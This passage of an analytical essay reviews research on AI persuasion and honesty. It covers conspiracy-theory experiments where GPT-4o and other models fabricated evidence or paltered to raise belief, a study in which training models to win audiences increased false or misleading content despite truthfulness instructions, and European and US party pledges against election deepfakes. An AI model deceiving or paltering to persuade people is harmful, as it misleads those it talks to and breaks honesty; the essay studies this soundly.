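The most direct evidence on lying concerns conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, separate from the rebuttal experiments on the Trump and Kirk attacks. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned those who answered between 25 and 75 to an AI that argued either for the theory or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

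The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed and permission to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So when both sides could lie, the truth had no advantage on average. But it did produce more large changes of mind, with 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moving by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

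The ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, did much the same in the second experiment. In the third, the researchers no longer let the model invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This constraint affected the two sides very differently.

| GPT-4o's task | Free to invent evidence | Told to use only accurate arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Argue for the conspiracy theory | 11.9 | 4.6 |
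| Argue against it | 12.9 | 11.0 |

*Average movement towards the AI's side, in points out of 100*

The side that had the facts against it lost about 7 points per conversation by giving up lies. The side that had the facts in its favour lost about 2, which could be due to chance. If every conversation costs the same and the effects add up, the side with the facts could make up its loss with 17% more conversations, while the other side would need 2.6 times as many.

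Part of the 7-point loss came from conversations in which GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory as instructed. This happened in 14.8% of the conversations in which it had to argue truthfully, often because it ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model kept 64% of the effect it had when it was free to lie, or between 7 and 8 points. A faction whose model followed the instruction more reliably would therefore lose about 4 points by giving up lies. Costello and colleagues did not preregister the third experiment and treat its results as exploratory.

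The side with the facts lost little partly because it had hardly been lying. When GPT-4o was free to invent evidence against a theory, only 4.5% of its checkable claims were false, and the truth constraint reduced this to 4.0%. When it argued for a theory, the constraint cut false claims from 22.8% to 5.9%. The comparison shows that a persuader with a strong case has little use for lies, but it doesn't show what would happen if that persuader lied often. The results for the model without safeguards give a hint, since it made false claims 11.8% of the time when arguing against theories and was no more persuasive than the ordinary model.

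Political questions may be a fairer test, because both sides usually have some real evidence. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 AI models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Telling a model to offer plenty of facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Across instructions, each extra checkable claim was associated with a 0.3-point larger shift in opinion.

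Models told to use more facts also got more of them wrong. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. But the errors do not seem to have increased persuasion. Telling a version of Meta's Llama model to use fabricated information did not make it significantly more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, though, false claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

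*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* likewise found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Listeners could hardly tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

A lie thus seems to be about as convincing as a truth, and its main advantage is that a speaker can invent one after running out of true claims. That would explain why the truth constraint hurt promoters of conspiracy theories so badly, while fabrication helped little on ordinary policy questions. Honesty can therefore leave a faction with fewer claims to make even when its case is good. Suppose the animal advocates' persuader makes 25 claims per conversation and 38% of them are wrong, as with GPT-4o above. Deleting the wrong ones would remove nine or ten claims. If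 each is really worth 0.3 points, the advocates would lose almost 3 points. They could avoid most of this loss by replacing the errors with true claims, and the main burden of honesty would then be the work of checking.

A faction would lose even less by forgoing personalisation and making the same public case to everyone, so that critics could answer it. Hackenburg and colleagues tested several ways of giving the AI information about the person it was talking to, including their politics and their reasons for their current view. Across these methods, personalisation added an average of only 0.4 points.

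Lying did not reliably worsen participants' impression of the AI either. In the first two conspiracy experiments, participants thought the AI arguing for the theory gave stronger arguments and more new information, and was less adversarial. But an analysis of all four experiments together found higher ratings for the AI arguing against the theory, so the evidence on which side made the better impression is mixed.

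In the fourth conspiracy experiment, 1,272 people each talked to one of four leading models from early 2026. The models all had their normal safeguards and were allowed to invent evidence.

| Model told to argue for the theory | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

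Claude was the most persuasive of the four models, though it made about half as many false claims as Grok or Gemini. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of its conversations, despite its instructions, and refused in another 15.6%. Developers can evidently build a model that is hard to use for this kind of lying, but a faction that wants to lie can choose one of the other three, which usually followed their instructions.

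### Refusing to mislead with true statements

GPT-4o still raised belief in false theories by 4.6 points on average under the truth constraint, although only 5.9% of its checkable claims were false. Even when it was free to lie, its most accurate conversations were about as persuasive as the others. Costello and colleagues found that belief rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the most accurate quarter of conversations in the first three experiments, respectively. They attribute this to paltering, since the AI could stress suggestive facts, leave out their context, or put two true claims side by side to imply a false one.

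A faction with a false case would lose this remaining effect if it also gave up paltering, because a full account of the evidence would not support its case.

It is less clear how much a faction with a good case loses by being honest. GPT-4o had to be accurate when it argued against the theories, but it did not have to be complete, so it may have left out awkward details, such as a real cover-up that made a false theory look plausible. A direct test would compare a persuader that says only true things with one that must also volunteer the best evidence on the other side. None of the experiments described here made that comparison.

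Suppose the animal advocates' persuader makes 25 accurate claims for banning cages, and to avoid paltering it must replace five of them with findings that favour cages, such as the study in which caged hens lived longer. If each unfavourable claim cancels one favourable claim, the persuader has the equivalent of 15 favourable claims. At 0.3 points per claim, full honesty would then reduce its effect by 3 points. This assumes that people simply add up claims. In practice, admitting that caged hens live longer might make people trust the advocate more, or it might make them think the advocate's case is weak.

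If the advocates' case would still persuade people who knew what it left out, the advocates should lose little support by telling them. Their opponents, who rely on one favourable study and omit ten others, would lose a lot. So when a faction estimates how much support it would lose by being fully honest, it is also estimating how much it depends on its audience's ignorance.

### Persuaders trained to win

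A faction that never decides to lie may still end up with a lying persuader if it rewards the system only for winning people over. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied this with two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Their procedure had four steps:

1. A model writes two versions of a sales pitch, a campaign statement or a social media post, based on a real product description, candidate biography or news story.
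2. GPT-4o-mini plays 20 audience members with different personalities, who comment on the two versions and choose one.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write like the winner. In one variant, the model also learns to predict the audience's comments.
4. Another model, GPT-4o, checks new messages from before and after training for false or misleading content.

The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout. The table shows results for the variant that learned from comments. A gain of 5 means the trained model beat the untrained one in 55% of contests.

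| Task | Model | Gain over untrained model | False or misleading before | False or misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content became more common in five of the six cases, but it remained fairly rare. The largest relative increase was 189%, for Qwen's social media posts, where it rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In the sixth case, Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. The paper's summary makes the trade-off look clearer than it was by pairing a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation. The gain was Llama's and the increase in disinformation was Qwen's, and the two were trained by different methods.

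The added falsehoods were also too few to explain most of the gains. Even if each extra false message had turned an even contest into a certain win, added disinformation would account for only about 0.7 of the 4.9 points gained by Llama's campaign statements and about 1.6 of the 7.5 gained by Qwen's social media posts. A faction that screened out false messages before sending them could probably keep most of the gains from training.

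El and Zou repeated the experiment with a simulated audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of by life stories. The same variant gained more votes than before, 4.9 points for Qwen and 7.1 for Llama, while election disinformation rose by only 8% and 2% respectively in relative terms. Populist rhetoric increased with both audiences. With the first, the share of Llama's campaign statements that contained it rose from 23% to 25%. One trained model described a candidate as standing up to the radical left's "assault on our Constitution", where the untrained version had called him a defender of the Constitution. Screening for false facts would not catch this change, even though the anger it invites may not be warranted by anything that has happened.

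Simulated voters are a poor guide to how real people punish lies, because real people can check a claim elsewhere or remember that it was false. El and Zou tested only the sales results on people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. But Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar pattern with human participants. They trained a scoring model on tens of thousands of real conversations and used it to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. Llama models then became 2.3 points more persuasive, while their share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points.

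When the same researchers instead trained Llama models to imitate about 9,000 especially persuasive conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 percentage points, with no clear change in persuasiveness. Training a persuader to compete harder therefore doesn't always make it lie more, but a faction that starts rewarding conversions has to keep checking what its persuader tells people, because it can't rely on an instruction to be truthful.

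### When both sides reach the same person

Most of these experiments measured how one persuader affected someone who heard nothing from the other side. In a real contest, the animal advocates' opponents would get to answer, and the gap in persuasiveness between the two sides may change when the same person hears both.

The corrections in the conspiracy experiments come close to such a reply. After GPT-4o without safeguards had argued for a theory, a second AI rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief in the theory then fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had been before the argument. When the ordinary GPT-4o had argued for the theory, the correction lowered belief by 15.4 points, again to below its starting level. An honest faction that can reply at once may therefore leave belief in a false claim lower than it was before rivals argued for it.

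Advocates trying to correct a rival's manipulation are unlikely to get conditions as favourable as the second AI's. It had the full transcript, including the first AI's instructions to mislead. Participants had just read that the first AI might have used fabricated information, and had confirmed they understood. The opponents' persuader would give voters no such warning, and the advocates usually wouldn't know what it had told them.

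In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a study of 83 people, 59% of those whose chatbots always disagreed with them changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those whose chatbots were balanced. Hearing both sides may therefore make a one-sided persuader considerably less effective. But 33% of those whose chatbots only reinforced their opinion also changed it, so some of the changes probably had little to do with the arguments. Each group had fewer than 30 people, and the study did not test whether a truthful chatbot can compete with a lying one.

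People's public statements may favour the honest side more than their private beliefs do. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Among participants who heard the case against a theory, the proportion who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2. Among those who heard the case for a theory, the proportion who would post in support rose by less than 9 points with Claude, Grok and Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

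The lying persuaders had changed what people thought but turned few of them into advocates. Costello and colleagues suggest that this could give debunking an advantage if rival bots were competing, because people would pass on the truth more readily than the lie. Their explanation is that sharing false claims can damage a person's reputation. If so, the honest side would benefit less in a dispute where neither position is embarrassing. For example, someone who had seen fabricated footage of happy hens could tell friends that farmers treat their animals well without hurting their own reputation.

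### How quickly the advantage fades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* contacted its participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations. Among the people who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, so the AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers still had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months.

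Hackenburg and colleagues checked sooner, after a month, and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. A single conversation therefore matters most shortly before a decision. If the advocates stayed away from AI persuaders in the last week before a vote, they would lose nearly all the influence those persuaders could have given them. If they did so two years before, they would lose little, unless their opponents kept talking to the same people. Researchers do not yet know whether repeated conversations make the effects last or add up.

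Fading does not help the honest side if a vote has already led to lock-in. It is also unclear whether opinions based on false claims fade faster than those based on accurate ones, since neither follow-up separated the two.

### Disputes about values

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that chatbots can also change people's moral values, which are harder to study than their views on policy proposals or conspiracy theories. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had one version of GPT-4o defend deontology, which holds that people must obey certain moral rules whatever the consequences, and another defend utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much they add to overall wellbeing. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

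Each chatbot moved people towards its own outlook. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by about 0.9 standard deviations in how deontological their judgements were and by about 1.0 in how utilitarian they were. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.5 and 0.7. The follow-up used the same dilemmas, so some people may have remembered the answers they had settled on without changing their general outlook. But in a second experiment, the shifts also affected how people judged social and political policies.

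In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then tried to make harsh judges more lenient and lenient judges harsher, without telling them. On a nine-point scale, lenient ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and harsh ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and the changes lasted for at least two weeks. Ratings of acts people had discussed with a neutral chatbot did not change. The participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which suggests they had not noticed the attempt to influence them. The sample was small and came from a single university.

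Persuaders of this kind may work best on people who are still open to both sides. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tested 336 people's responses to chatbots that argued from a political standpoint. Those with moderate views seemed easier to convince, while some with more extreme views may have become more entrenched. The conspiracy experiments included only people who were unsure, so their results apply best to the undecided public that the two factions are competing for and provide little evidence about each faction's committed supporters.

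In both moral experiments, the chatbots persuaded people in opposite directions. This casts doubt on the hope that a truth constraint will favor the better side in a contest of values. The constraint hurt promoters of conspiracy theories because the facts were against them. A chatbot can defend either utilitarianism or deontology without saying anything false, so the same rule would restrict neither side much. A side in such a dispute would lose little by giving up lies, but it would not gain the advantage that debunkers had over promoters of conspiracy theories.

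Other kinds of manipulation could still make a difference there. A persuader could choose only the dilemmas that make its own theory look attractive, or hide that it has an aim, as the chatbot in the experiment by Teng and colleagues did. Being open about the aim may make a persuader only slightly less effective, as it did in Orchinik and Rand's experiments on political persuasion. Nobody has shown that this also holds for moral views, which people may defend more fiercely once they know someone wants to change them.

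The dispute about cages is partly about facts and partly about values. If the veterinary evidence shows that cages cause hens chronic pain, the advocates would lose little by giving up lies, while their opponents would lose more. But accurate statements alone will not settle how much a hen's pain should count against a farmer's income. If most undecided voters already accept that the hens suffer and are unsure only whether it matters, the advocates' advantage on the facts will win them few votes.

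## Whether one side's restraint changes the other side's conduct

A faction loses less by being honest if its example makes its rivals more honest too. Jeff Kaufman thought the argument with Cord depended on how likely this is. In *Lying for the Cause*, he wrote that people who believe both sides are building a shared debate will object when an ally uses a trick they would hate an opponent to use. People who think opponents take no notice will see the objection as weakening their own side without gaining anything. Kaufman leaned towards the first view but found it frustrating that nobody had a good sense of how much effect such choices have.

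The original game gives a rough idea of how much restraint must change the opponents' conduct to be worthwhile. The advocates lose 5 points a round by staying honest and gain 15 when their opponents are honest. Restraint in a single round therefore raises their score only if it makes the opponents at least 33 percentage points more likely to be honest in that round. If it instead influenced the opponents in each of the next ten rounds, an increase of 3.3 percentage points in each would be enough.

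Researchers have so far studied only a few elections in which parties promised restraint in using AI, so nobody can estimate how one side's restraint affects the other side's conduct. Researchers would need about 30 campaigns in which one side refrained, and 30 in which it did not, to have a good chance of detecting a 33-point effect. For a 3.3-point effect, they would need about 3,500 of each. The few elections studied do show which parties make such promises, whether they keep them and what their rivals do meanwhile.

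### Who signed and who refused

European parties made at least three such promises in 2023 and 2024.

| | Swiss code, 2023 | EU code, 2024 | German agreement, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signed** | Greens, Green Liberals, Social Democrats, Centre, Evangelical People's Party | Ten European parties and seven national ones | SPD, CDU, CSU, Greens, FDP, Left |
| **Stayed out** | Swiss People's Party (SVP), Free Democrats (FDP) | Most national parties | Alternative for Germany (AfD), among others |
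| **Promised** | To declare AI-made images and sound, and not to use them in negative campaigns | To label AI content and not to fake candidates deceptively | To label AI content and not to put words in rivals' mouths with deepfakes |
| **Penalty** | None | None | None |

The Swiss People's Party, the largest party on the Swiss right, objected to a code between parties on the use of AI because it would be hard to say what counts as a negative campaign or who would monitor it, according to The Swiss Times' *Rules for Interacting with Artificial Intelligence by Political Parties*. Franz Grüter, one of the party's members of parliament, told Swissinfo that such a code would not stop private individuals or other political groups. Both objections have some merit. The Swiss Greens' *KI-Kodex* (2023), which sets out the code, doesn't define a negative campaign, so it might forbid even an accurate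 AI-drawn chart of an opponent's spending plans.

The German agreement is easier to apply, because people can usually check whether a politician said something. The SPD's *Vereinbarung zu einem fairen Bundestagswahlkampf* (2024) also bars signatories from knowingly spreading false claims and from using fake accounts to hide their identity. But a party that suspects a violation can only raise it with the other party's management. The EU code, International IDEA's *Code of Conduct for the 2024 European Parliament Elections* (2024), goes a little further by asking signatories to cooperate with independent observers and hold a review after the election.

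Parties that expect to gain little from AI images give up almost nothing by promising to label them. The Swiss Free Democrats had more to give up. The Swiss Times' *Federal elections 2023* (2023) reports that they launched a poster campaign with an AI-generated photo in July 2023. They declined to sign the code but made a separate promise not to misuse AI, particularly through deepfakes. So if signatories later use less AI than other parties, the difference may reflect who chose to sign rather than any effect of signing.

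### What the rivals did

In October 2023, shortly before the Swiss election, the SVP politician Andreas Glarner posted a fabricated video in which Sibel Arslan, a Green member of parliament, appeared to urge people to vote for his party. Arslan obtained a court order against the video rather than responding with a fake of her own. Her party's promise of restraint had evidently not stopped Glarner, though one incident can't show whether he would have posted more such videos without that promise.

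In the 2024 European election, a signatory of the EU code broke it. ANSA (2024) reported that Identity and Democracy, a far-right alliance that included France's Rassemblement National and Italy's Lega, would not join the code, but the official list of signatories published by International IDEA includes it. DFRLab's *Far-right parties employed generative AI ahead of European Parliament elections* (2024) identified dozens of AI-generated images in the alliance's campaigning, many showing migrants or portraying EU politicians unflatteringly, and found a label in only one case. DFRLab concluded that nearly all of these posts violated the code, though some of the images date from autumn 2023, before the code existed.

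Lega's case illustrates how a party can benefit from a promise without being bound by it. Alliance4Europe's *Salvini and Lega's electoral campaign uses non-watermarked AI images* counted 19 posts by Lega and its leader, Matteo Salvini, with apparently unmarked AI images. Lega had broken no promise, because only its European alliance had signed the code.

The most detailed figures are from Germany. *Party Equalization or Normalization Through Visual Generative AI* (Kruschinski and Votta, 2026) covers 68,994 Facebook and Instagram posts by 37 parties from the four weeks before the February 2025 federal election. Software flagged images and videos that might be AI-generated, and trained coders checked them. The AfD, a far-right party, used AI visuals in 7.0% of its posts, compared with about 0.3% each for the CDU/CSU, the SPD and the Greens. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, since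 the software missed about 18% of AI images in a test.

The agreement may not explain why the signatories showed more restraint than the AfD. Like the AfD, 22 of the 29 minor parties in the sample had not signed it, yet the researchers found no AI visuals in their posts, so a party can evidently refrain without a pledge. Kruschinski and Votta suggest other reasons why large parties might be cautious, including slower internal procedures and the damage to their reputation if journalists caught them misusing AI.

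The AfD had also adopted AI images long before the agreement. ISD's *The use of generative AI by the German Far Right* (2025) gathered 883 AI-generated posts from 92 accounts linked to the party between April 2023 and November 2024, or about 44 a month. Kruschinski and Votta found 497 in four weeks, but they covered far more accounts and the last weeks of a campaign, when parties post most. The higher count therefore doesn't show that the AfD exploited its rivals' restraint. Nobody has measured the AfD's use in the same way before and after the agreement.

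Even such a measurement would not test reciprocity, because the signatories ruled out any cooperation with the AfD, whatever it did in the campaign. If the AfD had labelled every image, it would have gained no coalition partner and no promise in return. The signatories restrained themselves unilaterally, and the party most likely to manipulate was not among them. A test of reciprocity would need an offer that the AfD could accept and consequences that depended on whether it accepted.

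These counts also measure AI images, which are not necessarily manipulative. For example, a cartoon of a politician deceives nobody. There is stronger evidence of deception on Instagram. *A new face of political advertising?* (Geise, Luther and colleagues, 2025) found that the AfD relied heavily there on portraits of "ordinary citizens" who did not exist. Someone who sees a worried pensioner endorse a party may reasonably assume that the pensioner is real.

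### Whether the restrained parties stayed restrained

The signatories in Germany did not respond to the AfD by posting AI images on the same scale, but not all of them kept their promise to label the ones they posted. Geise and colleagues found 68 AI-generated images, none of them labelled, on the Instagram accounts of the main parties and their youth organisations in the six weeks before the vote. The AfD posted 39, but 8 came from the CSU, which had promised to label such images unmistakably. Another 13 came from the SPD's youth organisation, which may not have considered itself bound by the promise.

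In a larger sample, Kruschinski and Votta found that the mainstream parties disclosed their use of AI more often than the AfD or the minor parties. The signatories therefore seem to have behaved better than their rivals without fully keeping their word. Neither study shows that their lapses were retaliation, since the figures would be the same if volunteers had forgotten the label.

In France, a party that had been targeted with AI images later became a leading user of them. For *Artificial Elections* (2024), Romano, Schueler and colleagues checked the official accounts of 38 parties and coalitions in May and June 2024 and found 51 posts with AI-generated images. Three parties on the right, Rassemblement National, Reconquête and Les Patriotes, had published 49 of them. Many of the images in Rassemblement National's campaign showed President Emmanuel Macron as responsible for a national crisis.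 The researchers found none from Macron's party, Renaissance. Two years later, AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026) studied the French municipal elections and named Renaissance among the heaviest users. Most of the parties' AI content was still unlabelled.

Renaissance held back in 2024, its rivals did not, and it then adopted their method, a pattern Cord would recognise. But AI tools had also become cheaper and better, and parties everywhere were replacing photographers and designers with them. AI Forensics does not report that Renaissance was responding to anyone, or that its images were as misleading as those aimed at Macron. If Renaissance had been retaliating, its messages would probably have attacked the parties that had attacked it, which a researcher could check.

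A clearer example of a party that refused to retaliate comes from the Netherlands. During the 2025 election campaign, a Facebook page with 130,000 followers, supposedly run by fans of Geert Wilders, posted hundreds of AI-generated images. One showed police leading away Frans Timmermans, leader of the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, in handcuffs. Others showed him beneath the word "CORRUPT" or handing a white man's money to a Muslim couple, according to DutchReview's *Two right-wing PVV MPs caught creating fake AI images of opposition leader*. The newspaper de Volkskrant then revealed that two members of parliament from Wilders's far-right party, the PVV, secretly ran the page. NL Times reports that the images had drawn dozens of death threats against Timmermans.

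GroenLinks-PvdA went to the police (Dutch News, *GroenLinks-PvdA reports PVV MPs over Timmermans AI threats*, 2025). Wilders apologised, which he rarely does, but said he had no power to remove the two MPs from his list of candidates. Timmermans called the apology "meaningless" without further measures, according to NL Times. The apology followed exposure and a criminal complaint, so it is hard to credit to Timmermans's restraint. Still, he may have found it easier to demand one because his own party had not been running a similar page.

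The PVV continued to use AI images after the scandal. The University of Amsterdam's *New CampAIgn Tracker reveals 90% of AI election content has no label* (2026) covers the local elections the following March. In the city of Lelystad, PVV candidates openly posted 37 of the 46 AI items it found. The count doesn't establish that the items were deceptive, so this open use could even be an improvement on a secret page.

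The Dutch page also shows a weakness in the German and French figures. Both studies examined only accounts that parties acknowledged or that researchers could link to them, so they would miss a party page disguised as a fan page. A signatory could therefore label everything on its official accounts, move its worst material to a page like this one, and appear restrained. If pledges lead parties to hide manipulation in this way, researchers may wrongly conclude that the pledges work.

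### Whether manipulation won votes

Rivals have less reason to copy a manipulator who gains nothing by it. The Dutch page received 74 million views between June and October 2025, according to EUobserver. On Facebook, the median AI post about the election drew about 23 times as much engagement as the median post without AI, though on TikTok posts without AI did better. A party strategist who looked only at the Facebook figures might well decide to copy the PVV.

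In August 2025, Dutch News (2025) reported that polls gave the PVV about 27 seats, down from the 37 it had won in 2023. The party won 26 in October. Two more months of the page's campaign brought no visible increase in support, though the party might have lost more without it. Timmermans resigned after his own party's poor result, and no study shows whether the images contributed to that.

In Germany, the AfD doubled its share of the vote between 2021 and 2025, to 20.8%. It had many advantages besides AI-generated images, including voters' discontent with the government and a large following on social media. CeMAS, a German organisation that monitors extremism, found AI-generated elements in 6.5% of the images it examined from the party's posts on X, and said the party had so far made only limited use of AI as a campaign tool. Kruschinski and Votta found that posts with AI visuals received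 more engagement than others, but did not measure votes. Parties may therefore imitate a rival's methods because they can see the engagement, even if the methods win no votes.

### Answering attacks with attacks

Political scientists were studying retaliation in campaigns long before AI, usually by counting attacks on opponents. In *Negative Campaigning* (2004), a study of US Senate elections, Richard Lau and Gerald Pomper found that candidates attacked more when their opponents attacked them. This is some evidence against Cord's claim that one side's choice of tactics doesn't affect the other's.

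The evidence is weaker than it first appears. A close race gives both candidates a reason to attack, so they may turn negative together even if neither is reacting to the other. Attacks can also be honest, which makes them an imperfect measure of manipulation. Even if attacks do provoke counterattacks, restraint may not be returned, because a losing candidate has a reason to attack even a rival who has never attacked anyone.

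Retaliation may also help a third party. In *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning* (2023), Vincenzo Galasso, Tommaso Nannicini and Salvatore Nunnari describe a field experiment they ran during an Italian mayoral election. A negative campaign against one candidate mainly benefited the third main candidate, who was neither the attacker nor the target. Their survey experiment with a fictitious election gave a similar result, and the attacker lost support in it. If the same happens with manipulation, a faction in a contest of three or more should hesitate before joining a fight between the other two. The dispute over cages has only two sides, so no third faction could benefit, though disgusted voters might stay at home.

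American politicians have openly defended answering in kind before the midterm elections of November 2026. In October 2025, the Republican Senate campaign committee released a deepfake of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, appearing to say on camera that every day of a government shutdown got better for his party. Schumer had said these words to a news outlet, but no such footage existed, and the video carried a small notice that it was AI-generated. The committee's communications director answered critics with a version of Cord's argument, saying that AI was here to stay and that campaigns had to adapt or lose.

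The office of California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, had begun imitating Donald Trump's posts in August 2025, with their capital letters and flattering AI images. Newsom said that anyone who disliked his posts should worry about the president's. His office had clearly chosen its tactics in response to an opponent's, which one would not expect from Cord's claim. But Newsom copied Trump's style more than any deception. Most of the posts were obvious parody, and a joke that depends on the audience recognising it is not manipulation.

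Neither example shows a campaign becoming more honest because its opponent was honest. The examples also cannot show how common deceptive AI is in the midterm campaign, because there are only two of them and journalists mostly report the most striking cases. No one has yet measured how many votes such material changes in these elections.

### The threat of exposure

The best-designed study of how to make politicians more honest tested a warning rather than a good example. In *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites* (2015), Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler randomly divided 1,169 legislators into three groups before the 2012 election. The legislators came from nine US states where the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact was active. One group received letters warning that being caught by fact-checkers in a false statement could damage their reputation and chances of re-election. A second group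 received letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, and the third received nothing.

Nyhan and Reifler then checked which legislators received a poor rating from PolitiFact or had a claim publicly questioned as inaccurate. This happened to fewer than 3% of those who had not received the warning, and to less than half that share of those who had. Because the letters were assigned at random, the difference is much better evidence of cause and effect than any comparison between parties that signed a pledge and parties that did not.

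The result still rests on a few dozen cases at most, because fact-checkers rarely examine state legislators. It also depends on what journalists noticed, so it can't show whether legislators told fewer lies overall or only fewer that were easy to catch. A legislator worried about a poor rating could also switch to paltering, which fact-checkers are likely to miss.

The letters worked, as far as they did, by reminding named politicians that someone might catch them. This did not require the politicians' opponents to behave any better. The advocates could use the same method by warning the egg industry's spokespeople that independent checkers would publish every false claim. Such a warning would have had less effect on the administrators of the Dutch page, who were hiding their names.
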